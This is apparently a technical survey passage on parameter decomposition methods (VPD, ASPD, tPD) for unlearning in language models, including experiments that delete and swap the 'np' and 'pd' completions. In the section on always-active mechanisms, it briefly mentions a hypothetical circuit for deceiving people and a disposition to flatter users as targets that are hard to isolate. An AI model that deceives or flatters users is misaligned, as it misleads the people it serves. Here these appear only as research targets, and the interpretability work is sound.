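SPD has two weaknesses that matter for unlearning. It tests its subcomponents only against random ablations, and its losses don't favour separating two mechanisms whose weights add up to a rank-one matrix. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses both by searching for the ablations that do the most damage and penalising subcomponents that are needed often. With these and some smaller changes, they decomposed an entire small language model.

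### Masks that do the most damage

VPD keeps SPD's masks, g + (1 − g)r, but computes the reconstruction loss twice, once with random values of r, as in SPD, and once with values chosen by gradient ascent. It gives the two losses equal weight. To choose the second set of values, it runs the network with the current masks and measures the KL divergence from the original output. It then moves every r in the direction that increases the divergence and clips it to between 0 and 1.

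The false decomposition from the previous section shows the difference. There, term A gave the wrong output on the retain input and term C cancelled the error. If both have an importance of 0 on that input, the output is

(2, 1) + (r_C − r_A)(1, 2)

With random masks, the mean squared error averages about 0.42. Starting from r_A = 0.2 and r_C = 0.9, gradient ascent lowers r_A to 0 and raises r_C to 1. The output becomes (3, 3), with an error of 2.5. Deleting A would give the same output, so here the search finds the harmful deletion by itself.

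With thousands of unneeded subcomponents, a random draw also nearly always leaves about half of their total strength in place, so training rarely includes cases where almost all of them are removed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition the same way but without the adversarial loss, and it reconstructed the model's output much less accurately when the values of r were small.

A thorough search at every training step would take too long, so VPD keeps its values of r from one batch of text to the next and improves them by three small steps each time. Training could in principle leave this search stuck at poor values, so for evaluation Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch and run it for more steps.

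The adversary also changed the explanations of single predictions. For example, 14 subcomponents were enough for the model to predict the closing bracket after "< u , v" when everything else was removed completely. The same 14 failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of everything else to remove.

### A lookup table that passes the easier test

Why insist on every combination of ablations, if the network works with all the unneeded parts gone? Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a decomposition that is only a lookup table. For every training text x, someone makes up a component θ_x that on its own gives the same output on x as the original network. It has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on all other texts. A last component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the sum come out right:

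θ_rest = θ − Σ θ_x

The components add up to the original weights, each text needs only one of them, and removing all the others leaves the output correct. But they can be built without looking inside the network. Such a decomposition is a more extreme version of the expert networks in the APD paper, and it would be useless for unlearning. Deleting the component for a forget text would subtract an arbitrary vector from the weights, with unpredictable effects on every other text. The stricter test rules out this decomposition, because θ_x plus half of another text's component is not a working network.

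The stricter test also lets us combine explanations of individual texts. If one text needs the components in set S₁ and another needs those in S₂, a network built from both sets should work on both texts. Deletion relies on the same property holding across all the texts in the retain set.

VPD has a leftover part of its own, the Delta component. For each weight matrix, it is

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

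so the parts always add up exactly. Its importance is fixed at 0, which means that the random and adversarial masks can remove any amount of it. A further loss keeps it small. Both push the model's computation into the subcomponents. This matters for unlearning because deleting subcomponents can't remove knowledge that sits in the Delta component.

### Circuits that add up to rank one

A rank-one subcomponent is simple, but it may still contain more than one mechanism. If two rank-one matrices have the same write vector, their sum also has rank one:

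UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ = U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ

The same is true if they have the same read vector. For example, let a forget piece read along (1, 0) and a retain piece read along (0, 1), and let both write (1, 1). Their sum is the two-by-two matrix of ones, which reads along (1, 1) and writes (1, 1). If a decomposition keeps this matrix as one subcomponent, we can only delete both mechanisms or neither, even though each could be removed without changing the other.

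Splitting the forget and retain pieces into separate subcomponents doesn't lower SPD's losses. If the forget piece is needed on 100 tokens and the retain piece on 100 others, a merged subcomponent has an importance of 1 on 200 tokens, and separate ones have an importance of 1 on 100 tokens each, so the importance loss is the same. If both pieces are ever needed on the same token, merging them gives a lower importance loss.

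Bushnaq and colleagues give a larger example using a construction from the forum post *Ping pong computation in superposition*. The construction divides a layer's neurons into blocks and sends the input back and forth between two of them, while a large negative bias switches off the others. Each circuit has its own pair of blocks, and only one circuit is active at a time. This fits 64 circuits into layers of width 21. Groups of eight circuits start from or end at exactly the same neurons, so each group's rank-one matrices add up to a single rank-one matrix. Eight subcomponents, one per group, are enough to satisfy the importance loss, so it does not push the decomposition to find all 64 circuits.

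This case matters most for unlearning. The circuits are distinct and never run at the same time, so one could remove any of them without harming the others. But they share neurons, and the older losses would not separate them.

VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty:

L_frequency = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c), where s_c = Σ |g_c|ᵖ

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum for s_c runs over those tokens. If every importance is 0 or 1, s_c is simply the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. Because of the logarithm, a subcomponent that twice as many tokens need costs more than twice as much. Take one group of eight circuits, each needed on 100 tokens of its own, and leave out the division by N:

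- one subcomponent needed on 800 tokens costs 800 · log₂(801), or about 7,717
- eight subcomponents needed on 100 tokens each cost 800 · log₂(101), or about 5,327

The importance loss is 800 whether or not the group is split. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance loss, so splitting the group lowers the weighted sum of the two by about a quarter.

The loss instead favors merging mechanisms that often occur together. Suppose that two mechanisms are each needed on 100 tokens of a batch and that their matrices add up to a rank-one matrix. With the same weights, splitting them gives a lower loss only if fewer than about 18 tokens need both. A forget mechanism that overlaps more than this with a retain mechanism may stay merged with it, unless the training text contains more examples that need only one of the two.

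The penalty can also be justified in terms of storage. An error in a subcomponent's numbers does harm on every token where the subcomponent is needed, so frequently needed subcomponents have to be specified more precisely, which takes more bits. But Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they aren't confident it is the best choice.

Part of the motivation was that some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed along the read vector and another when they pointed the opposite way. The published decomposition still contains two-sided subcomponents. For instance, one in the second layer responds positively to grammatical words and negatively to content words, though this may be a single distinction in the model.

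### Decomposing a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions.

VPD replaces SPD's small importance networks with one large transformer. This transformer receives the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text and predicts every importance at once, so it can distinguish two inputs that produce the same activation in a subcomponent. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. It is needed only to find the subcomponents, and a model edited using them would run without it.

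The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. A token needed 205 subcomponents on average, or 2.1% of those still alive.

To see how much these subcomponents capture, Bushnaq and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. They also worked out how far into its own training the original model had been when it had the same cross-entropy:

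| What they kept | Cross-entropy | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the Delta component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row suggests that the Delta component holds little of the model's knowledge. The last two rows are less impressive than they look, because a rise from 2.71 to 2.94, though small in absolute terms, takes the model back to where it was after about an eighth of its training. So the subcomponents rated as unneeded still contribute something collectively. An unlearning edit would delete far fewer of them.

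Most subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. For example, several respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon, and Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's emoticons by editing one of these subcomponents.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for this kind of analysis is the transcoder, a wide, sparse network trained to compute an MLP layer's output from its input. Some transcoders also write directly to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised it less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

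The comparison favoured VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best transcoders raised the cross-entropy by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that earlier transcoders had already distorted. Under the wrong conditions, cross-entropy rose by 1.6 to 3.5. With VPD, it rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on distorted activations had partly learned to correct one another's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. For unlearning, VPD's stability probably matters more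 than the best score, because deleting part of a model puts the rest under conditions it wasn't trained for.

### Feature splitting

Transcoders, like sparse autoencoders, are prone to feature splitting. Splitting would be dangerous in weight space. If a decomposition split a mechanism UVᵀ into three full-strength copies, each marked as needed on a third of the inputs, the copies would add up to 3UVᵀ, and the Delta component would have to contain −2UVᵀ to bring the total back to UVᵀ. On any input, the one copy marked as needed would give the right answer by itself. But deleting the copy that seems to serve only the forget set would remove the mechanism from the model for every input.

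VPD's masks penalise this. On any input, the total strength of the mechanism is

1 + r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃

where r₁ and r₂ belong to the other two copies and r₃ to the Delta component. The correct value is 1, but the masks can produce anything from −1 to 3. The only way to remove this error while keeping the copies is to mark more of them as needed, which costs more than having a single subcomponent.

To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use (counting those that activate at least once in a million tokens) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't split features just because more subcomponents are available. They also report that the splitting they had seen in SPD, when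 the weight on the importance loss was too high, came mostly from a flaw in SPD's clipping function, which allowed masks slightly below zero.

A second test compared small and large decompositions. In the smaller of two transcoders, 57.0% of the features had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This result is weaker than it seems, because VPD's runs don't resemble one another much. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its best match in another run was 0.48 for write vectors, 0.52 for read vectors, and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 if they wrote to one layer and 0.61 if they wrote to several.

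Goodfire, where the lead researchers work, tells general readers that parts with VPD's properties are real computational structure. Bushnaq and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They suspect that a network may have many different mechanistically faithful decompositions, and they don't know how much weight to put on agreement between runs. Unlearning doesn't need a unique decomposition, but two runs might yield different candidate deletions for the same forget set, and one would have to test both.

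### How much robustness is enough?

VPD is supposed to find subcomponents that one can ablate in any combination when they aren't needed. The published decomposition falls well short of this. Bushnaq and colleagues let a new adversary search for harmful masks and measured the KL divergence from the original model:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
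| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even a divergence of 0.83 is substantial, more than twice that between a 90/10 split and a 50/50 split. At 40.2, the output is almost unrelated to the original. Yet the adversary could scale down only the parts that the importance network had rated as at least partly unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness isn't desirable. In superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little noise. Suppose that 100 idle circuits each change some activation by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all of them leaves the activation unchanged, because their effects cancel. But an adversary can remove only the 50 that push downwards, which shifts the activation by 5. To be robust against this, a decomposition would have to count all 100 circuits as needed, although the network isn't using any of them.

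The paper uses unlearning as an example. Someone who wants a model to forget some biology would remove the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. This selection would be unlikely to match the pattern of noise on some unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would be limited to that input. The danger is that one choice of masks could change the output on many inputs. So for evaluation, the adversary must use the same values of r on all the texts in a batch.

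The argument is convincing, but it doesn't explain away these results, because the adversary already had to use shared values across 128 texts of 512 tokens each and so could not adapt its choices to the noise on single texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that much better results should be possible. They suggest, among other things, concentrating the search on sums of subcomponents that other texts in the batch need. That would be a very relevant test for unlearning, since a deletion removes this kind of sum.

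For now, the paper proposes a practical standard in which a decomposition counts as robust enough if it withstands the ablations that people will actually want to make, on the inputs they care about. A deletion is one of an astronomical number of possible masks, and it may well be harmless even if the worst mask is not. But showing that it is harmless requires making the deletion and testing the model on the retain set, and even good performance on that set would not rule out a redundant mechanism that still produces the forgotten answer.

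### Mechanisms that are always in use

Like APD, VPD can tell mechanisms apart only if some inputs need one and not the other. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper asked whether this dependence on rarely used components was a problem, guessing that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. A circuit for deceiving people, for example, might be rare in ordinary training text but active much of the time in a model that had learned to deceive.

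One of the researchers replied that VPD can find components that nearly every token needs, and gave the model's attention to the previous token as an example. In the second layer, this behavior depends mainly on two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. One has nonzero importance on 96.7% of tokens and the other on 99.8%. Both are spread over several attention heads, so no single head contains the mechanism.

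The researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble if one layer had many circuits that were all used on every token. Two circuits that are each used very often, but not always together, should be separable in theory, because separating them lowers the training loss. The researcher didn't know whether the optimisation would separate them in practice. If two circuits are always used on the same tokens, separating them doesn't lower the loss.

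Many unlearning targets are among the easier cases for parameter decomposition. Few texts mention any particular person or virus strain, so a mechanism specific to one of them should be inactive on most inputs. A general disposition, such as flattering the user, could be much harder to isolate.

### Tying components to activation features

VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, and in a deep model this signal must pass back through many layers to reach an early matrix. Cao and colleagues suspect this is one reason VPD did poorly in their tests on larger models. In September 2026, they proposed activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which bases each weight component on a feature of the model's activations and learns from each matrix's own output.

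ASPD includes a sparse autoencoder, which turns the residual stream h into a list of numbers z, with about 32 of them above zero for a typical token. The same numbers act as switches for the rank-one components of a weight matrix W. Component c is on when z_c is above zero and off otherwise. If x is the input to W, the switched-on components together output

ŷ = Σ (V_c · x) U_c

where the sum runs over the components that are on. Training minimises

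‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt stream. (In practice, Cao and colleagues scale both errors and add some standard refinements.) Each component is therefore tied to one feature, which indicates what the component is for. A transcoder is closely related, but there a single vector decides both whether a unit is on and how much it reads. ASPD can learn the two separately.

Cao and colleagues decomposed only the output matrix of one attention layer in Qwen-3-8B, the largest model they tried. They decomposed every attention and MLP matrix only in GPT-2 small, splitting the 72 matrices into 442,368 components.

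Cao and colleagues tested whether components are interpretable by using a language model as a judge. It saw four texts on which one component is active and one on which a different component is active, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. On Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time for ASPD and 22% for VPD. On Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% and 20% of the time. On GPT-2 small, it was right 68% of the time for ASPD and 37% for VPD, though VPD's score rose to 53% when only importances above 0.1 were counted. VPD is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might narrow these gaps, although adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't help.

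ASPD's edits were more selective than VPD's in the deletion test, where VPD did no better than chance. On Qwen, ASPD's edits concentrated the change on the chosen feature 6.7 times as strongly as deleting the same number of random components did. The ratio was 2.7 on Gemma and 3.1 on GPT-2 small. However, even on Qwen, only about 5% of the total change in feature activations fell on the chosen feature, and the rest fell on features that were supposed to stay the same.

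ASPD's design may be part of the reason. It drops two of VPD's requirements, that the components add up to the original weights and that the model still works when any combination of unneeded components is removed. While ASPD runs, a component that is switched off contributes nothing, however much its read vector overlaps with the input. The edited model has no such switches, so subtracting UVᵀ from W changes the output by (V · x)U on every token, including those where the component was off. ASPD's training does not keep this change small or harmless. Without the second requirement, ASPD also has no built-in protection against feature splitting.

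Cao and colleagues tried putting the requirements back on a transcoder that they treated as a parameter decomposition. Adding a loss for random ablations lowered its interpretability score on Qwen from 60% to 22%, close to guessing, and made its edits no more selective than deleting random components. They still expect that components which can be removed independently would be easier to edit, but leave combining the two approaches to future work.

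## Decomposing only the mechanisms used on chosen inputs

VPD found almost 10,000 subcomponents in a small language model, but someone who wants to remove one fact doesn't need most of them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested saving compute by running the decomposition on a chosen part of the data and recovering only the subcomponents that matter there. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey published a method of this kind, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*.

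tPD takes two collections of inputs. It decomposes the mechanisms that the model uses on the target data. The non-target data, a sample of the model's ordinary training text, keeps the resulting subcomponents from interfering with everything else. For unlearning, the target data would be the forget set or something close to it, and the non-target data would stand in for the retain set.

### Why the forget set alone is not enough

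Running SPD on only the forget set would be simpler, much as Christensen and Smith did with their two sentences about athletes. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this, activating only feature 2, on the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix and expands them again.

Each column of the network's first matrix maps one feature to its direction in the plane. A subcomponent UVᵀ contributes VᵢU to column i. When only feature 2 is present, the network multiplies every entry of V except V₂ by zero, so the other entries can take any value without affecting the output. Suppose the correct second column is U and V is (0.7, 1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Deleting this subcomponent erases feature 2, as intended, but it also subtracts 70% of feature 2's direction from the column for feature 1 and adds 40% of it to the column for feature 3.

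SPD's faithfulness loss doesn't prevent this, because other subcomponents can make up the difference from the original weights. The 2025 forum post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* calls these "filler" components. In a normal run, the random masks partly switch on the fillers, which disturbs the output, so training shrinks them to zero. But when feature 2 is the only input, a filler with zero weight on feature 2 doesn't disturb the output. In Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiment, the unneeded subcomponents kept nonzero weights for every feature except feature 2.

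### Two streams of data

tPD rebuilds each weight matrix as

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ (W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ)

The bracketed term is the Delta component. VPD has a loss that keeps it small, but tPD lets it have full rank and any size. Since the subcomponents only need to cover the target data, Delta holds most of the model.

As before, each mask m_c lies between the subcomponent's importance g_c and 1. Every training step uses one batch from each stream and sets the masks differently for the two:

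- on target data, an adversary chooses every m_c, and an m_Δ between 0 and 1 for each matrix, to change the output as much as possible
- on non-target data, m_Δ is always 1 and the m_c are random

On target data, the subcomponents must produce the right output with or without Delta, the rest of their matrix. This also guards against the last-layer shortcut that worried Christensen and Smith. The shortcut leaves the subcomponents in earlier layers empty, so the adversary can stop the network from producing the answer by removing Delta from those layers and restoring the original last layer, which has no shortcut.

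On non-target data, setting m_Δ to 1 simplifies the equation to

W′ = W − Σ_c (1 − m_c) U_c V_cᵀ

This is the original matrix with a random fraction of each subcomponent removed, and any change in the output counts as an error. Such a removal is very close to what an unlearning edit does. VPD's masks are less like a deletion because they weaken thousands of other parts at the same time. However, tPD uses its adversary only on the target data. The retain set, where a deletion causes unwanted changes, is tested only with random masks, which is a weaker test.

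In the earlier two-by-two example, the forget input alone left k open in a term that reads along (1 + k, 1 − k) and writes (1, 2). The non-target data settles it. The term reads k from the retain input (0.5, −0.5), so if its importance there is 0 and its mask is m, the output is

(2, 1) − (1 − m) k (1, 2)

The mean squared error averages about 0.83k² over all random draws of m. Training can remove this error by raising the importance on the retain input, which increases the importance penalty, or by setting k to 0, which leaves the penalty unchanged.

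### What goes into Delta

The importance penalty applies to both streams. Vigouroux and Sharkey double its weight on non-target data because fewer subcomponents are active there.

Training moves a mechanism into Delta if the model uses it only on non-target data. As a subcomponent, the mechanism would need high importance on that data, which would add to the penalty. As part of Delta, it is always fully on for non-target data and adds no penalty. The adversary can remove it on target data, but nothing there depends on it. A mechanism that the model needs on target data can't go into Delta, because the adversary would remove it there. A mechanism that the model uses on both streams stays a subcomponent with high importance on both, which is a sign that deleting it would do harm.

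This also separates some pairs of mechanisms that SPD would leave merged. VPD needed a frequency penalty to split a forget piece and a retain piece that add up to a rank-one matrix. If each piece is needed on a different 100 tokens, the merged subcomponent in tPD has a penalty of 100 on the target data and, with the doubled weight, 200 on the non-target data. Putting the retain piece in Delta reduces the total from 300 to 100. So tPD still favours the split that matters most for unlearning, although Vigouroux and Sharkey list no frequency penalty among their losses. Two mechanisms that the model uses only on the target data can stay merged.

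Unneeded subcomponents caused some problems in a larger experiment, where the target data was CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey added a loss computed with Delta off and every subcomponent fully on, to keep the unneeded ones from interfering with the output. They also used weight decay to pull those subcomponents towards zero.

### Checks on toy networks

When tPD targeted feature 2, it found one subcomponent in each of the three matrices of the five-feature network. The subcomponents in the first and last matrices resembled those for feature 2 in a full decomposition. In the identity matrix, which all five features share, tPD found only the slice that maps feature 2's direction to itself. When it targeted features 1, 2 and 3, it recovered the whole identity matrix.

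A slice like this could mislead someone who looks only at the target data, where it seems to belong to feature 2. If the five directions form a regular pentagon, the other four each have a component along feature 2's direction (31% of their length for the two neighbours and −81% for the other two). Deleting the slice would remove that component and leave the features on a single line. The slice's importance on non-target data should reveal this problem, because the other features also depend on the slice.

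Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied tPD to the compressed-computation network, in which 100 functions share 50 neurons, with inputs 5, 10 and 15 as the target. tPD found exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each function, and these stayed inactive on the other 97 inputs. A full decomposition needs room for at least 100 subcomponents in each matrix, but tPD worked with room for as few as five. It also converged in about 500 training steps instead of about 2,500.

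This is good evidence that the two streams work as intended, since the naive method cannot keep its subcomponents inactive on inputs it was not trained on. As with SPD, the evidence is weaker for hard cases, because this network's inputs are easy to tell apart.

### Checks on a language model

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether different runs agree. They used the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, with two prompts as the target, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Both are very common in Python code, and the model completes them correctly with "np" and "pd". The non-target data came from the Pile, the model's training text.

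In two tPD runs from different random starting points, the read vectors of matched subcomponents agreed very well, and so did most of the write vectors. Each subcomponent was matched with the closest one in the other run. In VPD's full decompositions of the same model, the average cosine similarity between matched vectors was only about 0.5. The comparison somewhat favors tPD, because there is far less to decompose on two short prompts. The read vectors also have to respond to a handful of target activations and as little as possible to everything else, which probably leaves few good choices.

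The write vectors agreed less well in the query and key matrices, which determine how much one token attends to another. The model computes each attention score as the dot product of a query and a key. Rotating both by the same angle leaves the score unchanged, so a decomposition can drift away from the model's actual vectors and still give the right output. The adversary should limit this drift, since a rotated query must still work with the original key, but Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently saw some. If a subcomponent has drifted, subtracting it to delete a mechanism leaves part of the original behind. For example, if the learned write vector has the right length but a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, the remainder is about 45% as long as the true vector. On target data, the adversary would penalise a remainder that affects the output.

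Their other check compared nested targets. If tPD finds real mechanisms, a run on both prompts should give roughly the subcomponents for "numpy" and those for "pandas" put together. The joint run gave 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt runs:

| Where the match is | Subcomponents |
| --- | --- |
| "numpy" run only | 18 |
| "pandas" run only | 19 |
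| Both runs | 32 |
| No strong match | 8 |

Suppose the forget set is the completion "np" and the model must keep "pd". Of the 50 subcomponents that match the "numpy" run, only the 18 without a match in the "pandas" run are obvious candidates for deletion. The other 32 seem to serve both prompts, and some presumably do more general work, such as recognising an import statement.

### When mechanisms merge

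In the full decomposition of the same model, the two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents, about 22 times as many as tPD found. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that on narrow target data, tPD may combine several mechanisms into one subcomponent. This happens when two mechanisms in the same matrix always act together on the target data and the amount each one reads stays constant.

With so little data, the decomposition is likely to merge many mechanisms. Activations at a token in this model don't depend on later tokens, so "import" produces the same activations in both prompts. Each matrix therefore receives only five different activation vectors from the target data. Five rank-one terms, one for each vector, are enough to reproduce the matrix's output on all five, however many mechanisms it contains. The model's 24 decomposed matrices therefore need at most 120 terms in total. The number of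 subcomponents in such a run is very weak evidence of how many mechanisms the model uses.

Merging can go unnoticed during training and still spoil a deletion. In the two-by-two example, suppose that the only target input is (0.8, 0.2). The forget term reads 1 from it and the retain term reads 0.6, so the output is

(1, 2) + 0.6 (2, 1) = (2.2, 2.6)

A single subcomponent that reads along (1, 1) and writes (2.2, 2.6) gives the same output. Its importance penalty is lower, because only one subcomponent is active instead of the two in the correct decomposition. The adversary can't expose it, because Delta contributes nothing on this input. If the non-target data consists of (0.5, −0.5), that data doesn't expose the merged subcomponent either, because it reads zero there.

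Deleting the merged subcomponent turns the target output into (0, 0) and leaves the non-target output unchanged. But a rewording of the forget example might produce the activations (0.5, 0.5) and use only the forget term. The deletion would change its output from (1, 2) to (−1.2, −0.6), whereas deleting the true forget term would give (0, 0). The merged subcomponent removes too much because it includes a contribution from the retain term, which this input doesn't use. Adding the rewording to the target data would rule out the merged subcomponent, since it gives the wrong output there.

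### Choosing the forget set

Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing target data that splits the mechanisms of interest as finely as the application requires, while activating as few others as possible. These two aims conflict in unlearning. Using a single prompt for each fact keeps the run small but makes tPD more likely to merge mechanisms. Using many rewordings varies how much each mechanism contributes, which helps tPD separate them, but also activates more mechanisms.

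Rewording the target prompts may not be enough to separate two mechanisms. If every target prompt about the Challenger disaster names the shuttle, recognising the name and recalling the accident always occur together, and tPD may put them in one subcomponent wherever they share a matrix. A question about the shuttle's first flight uses the name without the accident. Such questions belong to the retain set, but it makes sense to include some of them in the target data too, so that tPD has to account for the name separately. The target data then contains more than the forget set. The same is true of the joint run on "numpy" and "pandas" if the goal is to remove only one of the two completions.

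A random sample of training text will seldom include close neighbours of the forget set, such as mentions of the Challenger's first flight, so it does little to stop the subcomponents from affecting that knowledge. Adding more such examples would be easy, though Vigouroux and Sharkey did not test it. A random sample may also contain the forget knowledge itself, as the Pile does with "import numpy as np". This doesn't spoil the decomposition, because the subcomponents count as important on those tokens. But anyone who uses importance on non-target data to decide what is safe to delete should remove those tokens first.

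Removing unrelated material from the target data also helps. For the CSS experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed all comments because they are in ordinary language and would have brought in mechanisms for English.

### What it costs

The CSS run used about 7% of the computation of VPD's full decomposition of the same model. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimated this by counting the arithmetic in the matrix multiplications, including the adversary's steps. The main savings come from shorter training and fewer subcomponents:

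| | Full decomposition | CSS only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Subcomponents available | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Subcomponents found | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Needed per token | 205 | 90 |

The network that predicts the importances was also smaller. Each step takes more compute than one would estimate from these numbers, because tPD processes a non-target batch as well. But the compute needed to run a decomposed matrix is proportional to the number of subcomponents available. For the first matrix of an MLP layer, VPD's 3,072 subcomponents take about 23.6 million operations per token, and tPD's 400 take about 3.1 million.

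Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the CSS decomposition was at least as accurate as the full decomposition, with a mean KL divergence of 0.45 under adversarial masks, although CSS may well be easier to predict than the Pile as a whole. They also ran the model with only the 1,638 subcomponents. Its predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. The subcomponents therefore hold much of what the model needs for CSS, but a divergence of 0.6 is still a noticeable loss.

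The saving applies to one target at a time. A company that receives many deletion requests would need a new run for each request or group of requests, and about 14 runs the size of the CSS one would use as much compute as the full decomposition. Narrower targets should need less, since the two-prompt run had only 1,920 subcomponents available and took 30,000 steps.

The comparison is mostly hypothetical for larger models, because nobody has published a full VPD decomposition of a model bigger than the four-layer one. Cao and colleagues applied ASPD to models with up to 8 billion parameters, but they did not require that unneeded components can be removed in any combination. tPD keeps a version of that requirement. Vigouroux and Sharkey have applied tPD to models with up to 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, about three times as many parameters as the four-layer model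 has, and used it to delete and rewire the "np" and "pd" completions.

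## Deleting and editing components in language models

Researchers have tried only a few edits to parameter components in language models, mostly in models no bigger than GPT-2 small. The clearest deletion so far is in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which removes the completions "np" and "pd".

### Erasing two completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD to a 12-layer transformer, with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the target data and ordinary Pile text as the non-target data. They deleted the resulting 248 subcomponents one at a time and measured the KL divergence from the original model on both prompts. Some deletions changed only the "np" prediction, some only the "pd" prediction, and some both. Every deletion changed at least one prediction, because tPD puts the parts of the weights that neither prediction depends on into the Delta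 component.

To check for side effects, each edited model was run on more than 100,000 tokens of Pile text, excluding passages that contained either prompt. The recorded measure was the 99th percentile of divergence across tokens. Some of the subcomponents that serve both prompts also matter for much other text. For instance, a few are active at the beginning of every line. The subcomponents that serve only one prompt were highly specific to it, although the two prompts differ by a single word.

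Deleting the specific subcomponents completely suppressed the chosen completion, and the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. A divergence of 0.01 is very small, about what results if the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the edited one gives them 57% and 43%.

For comparison, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model using only the two prompts, with no non-target data and no Delta component. The subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions on both prompts, but deleting any of them had large side effects on other text. So a decomposition can reproduce the model's predictions on the forget set and still be useless for deletion, as the two-by-two example suggested. Christensen and Smith had decomposed GPT-2 small in much the same way, but reported no test on ordinary text.

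### Swapping the answers

It is much easier to break a prediction than to redirect it, so Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried to make the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Take one subcomponent that serves the first prompt, U₁V₁ᵀ, and one from the same matrix that serves the second, U₂V₂ᵀ. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts they read from their own prompts. The edit replaces the two subcomponents with

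(s₂/s₁) U₂V₁ᵀ + (s₁/s₂) U₁V₂ᵀ

On the "numpy" prompt, the first term now outputs s₂U₂, which the "pandas" prompt used to produce. The read vectors stay the same.

Editing two pairs of components in the tenth layer made the model swap the completions "np" and "pd", even when the prompts appeared inside ordinary code. One pair is in the attention matrix that carries information from the library's name to the word "as", and the other is in the MLP's output matrix. The edited model's divergence from the original stayed below 0.1 on most Pile tokens, including places where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for other reasons.

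This result is stronger evidence than the deletion in one respect, because tPD trains its subcomponents to be removable but does not train them to work with another subcomponent's write vector. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose the two pairs in advance because they looked promising, and tried no others, so they did not pick the result from many attempts.

They also call this a relatively easy target for unlearning, since the model has memorised two short sequences that each end in a particular token. They removed only the link between a phrase and a token, which is far less than all the model knows about numpy. Low divergence on random Pile text is also weak evidence that the edit spared close neighbours of the deleted knowledge, such as "import seaborn as sns".

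### CSS can only partly be separated

CSS code is a much broader target. With only the 1,638 subcomponents that tPD found for it, the four-layer model predicts CSS roughly as the full model does. On other kinds of text, it tends to predict the same token repeatedly, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python.

Deleting the same 1,638 subcomponents to remove the model's ability on CSS would also damage its performance on the retain set, because many of them are active on other text. This overlap is expected, since CSS is full of numbers, brackets and English words.

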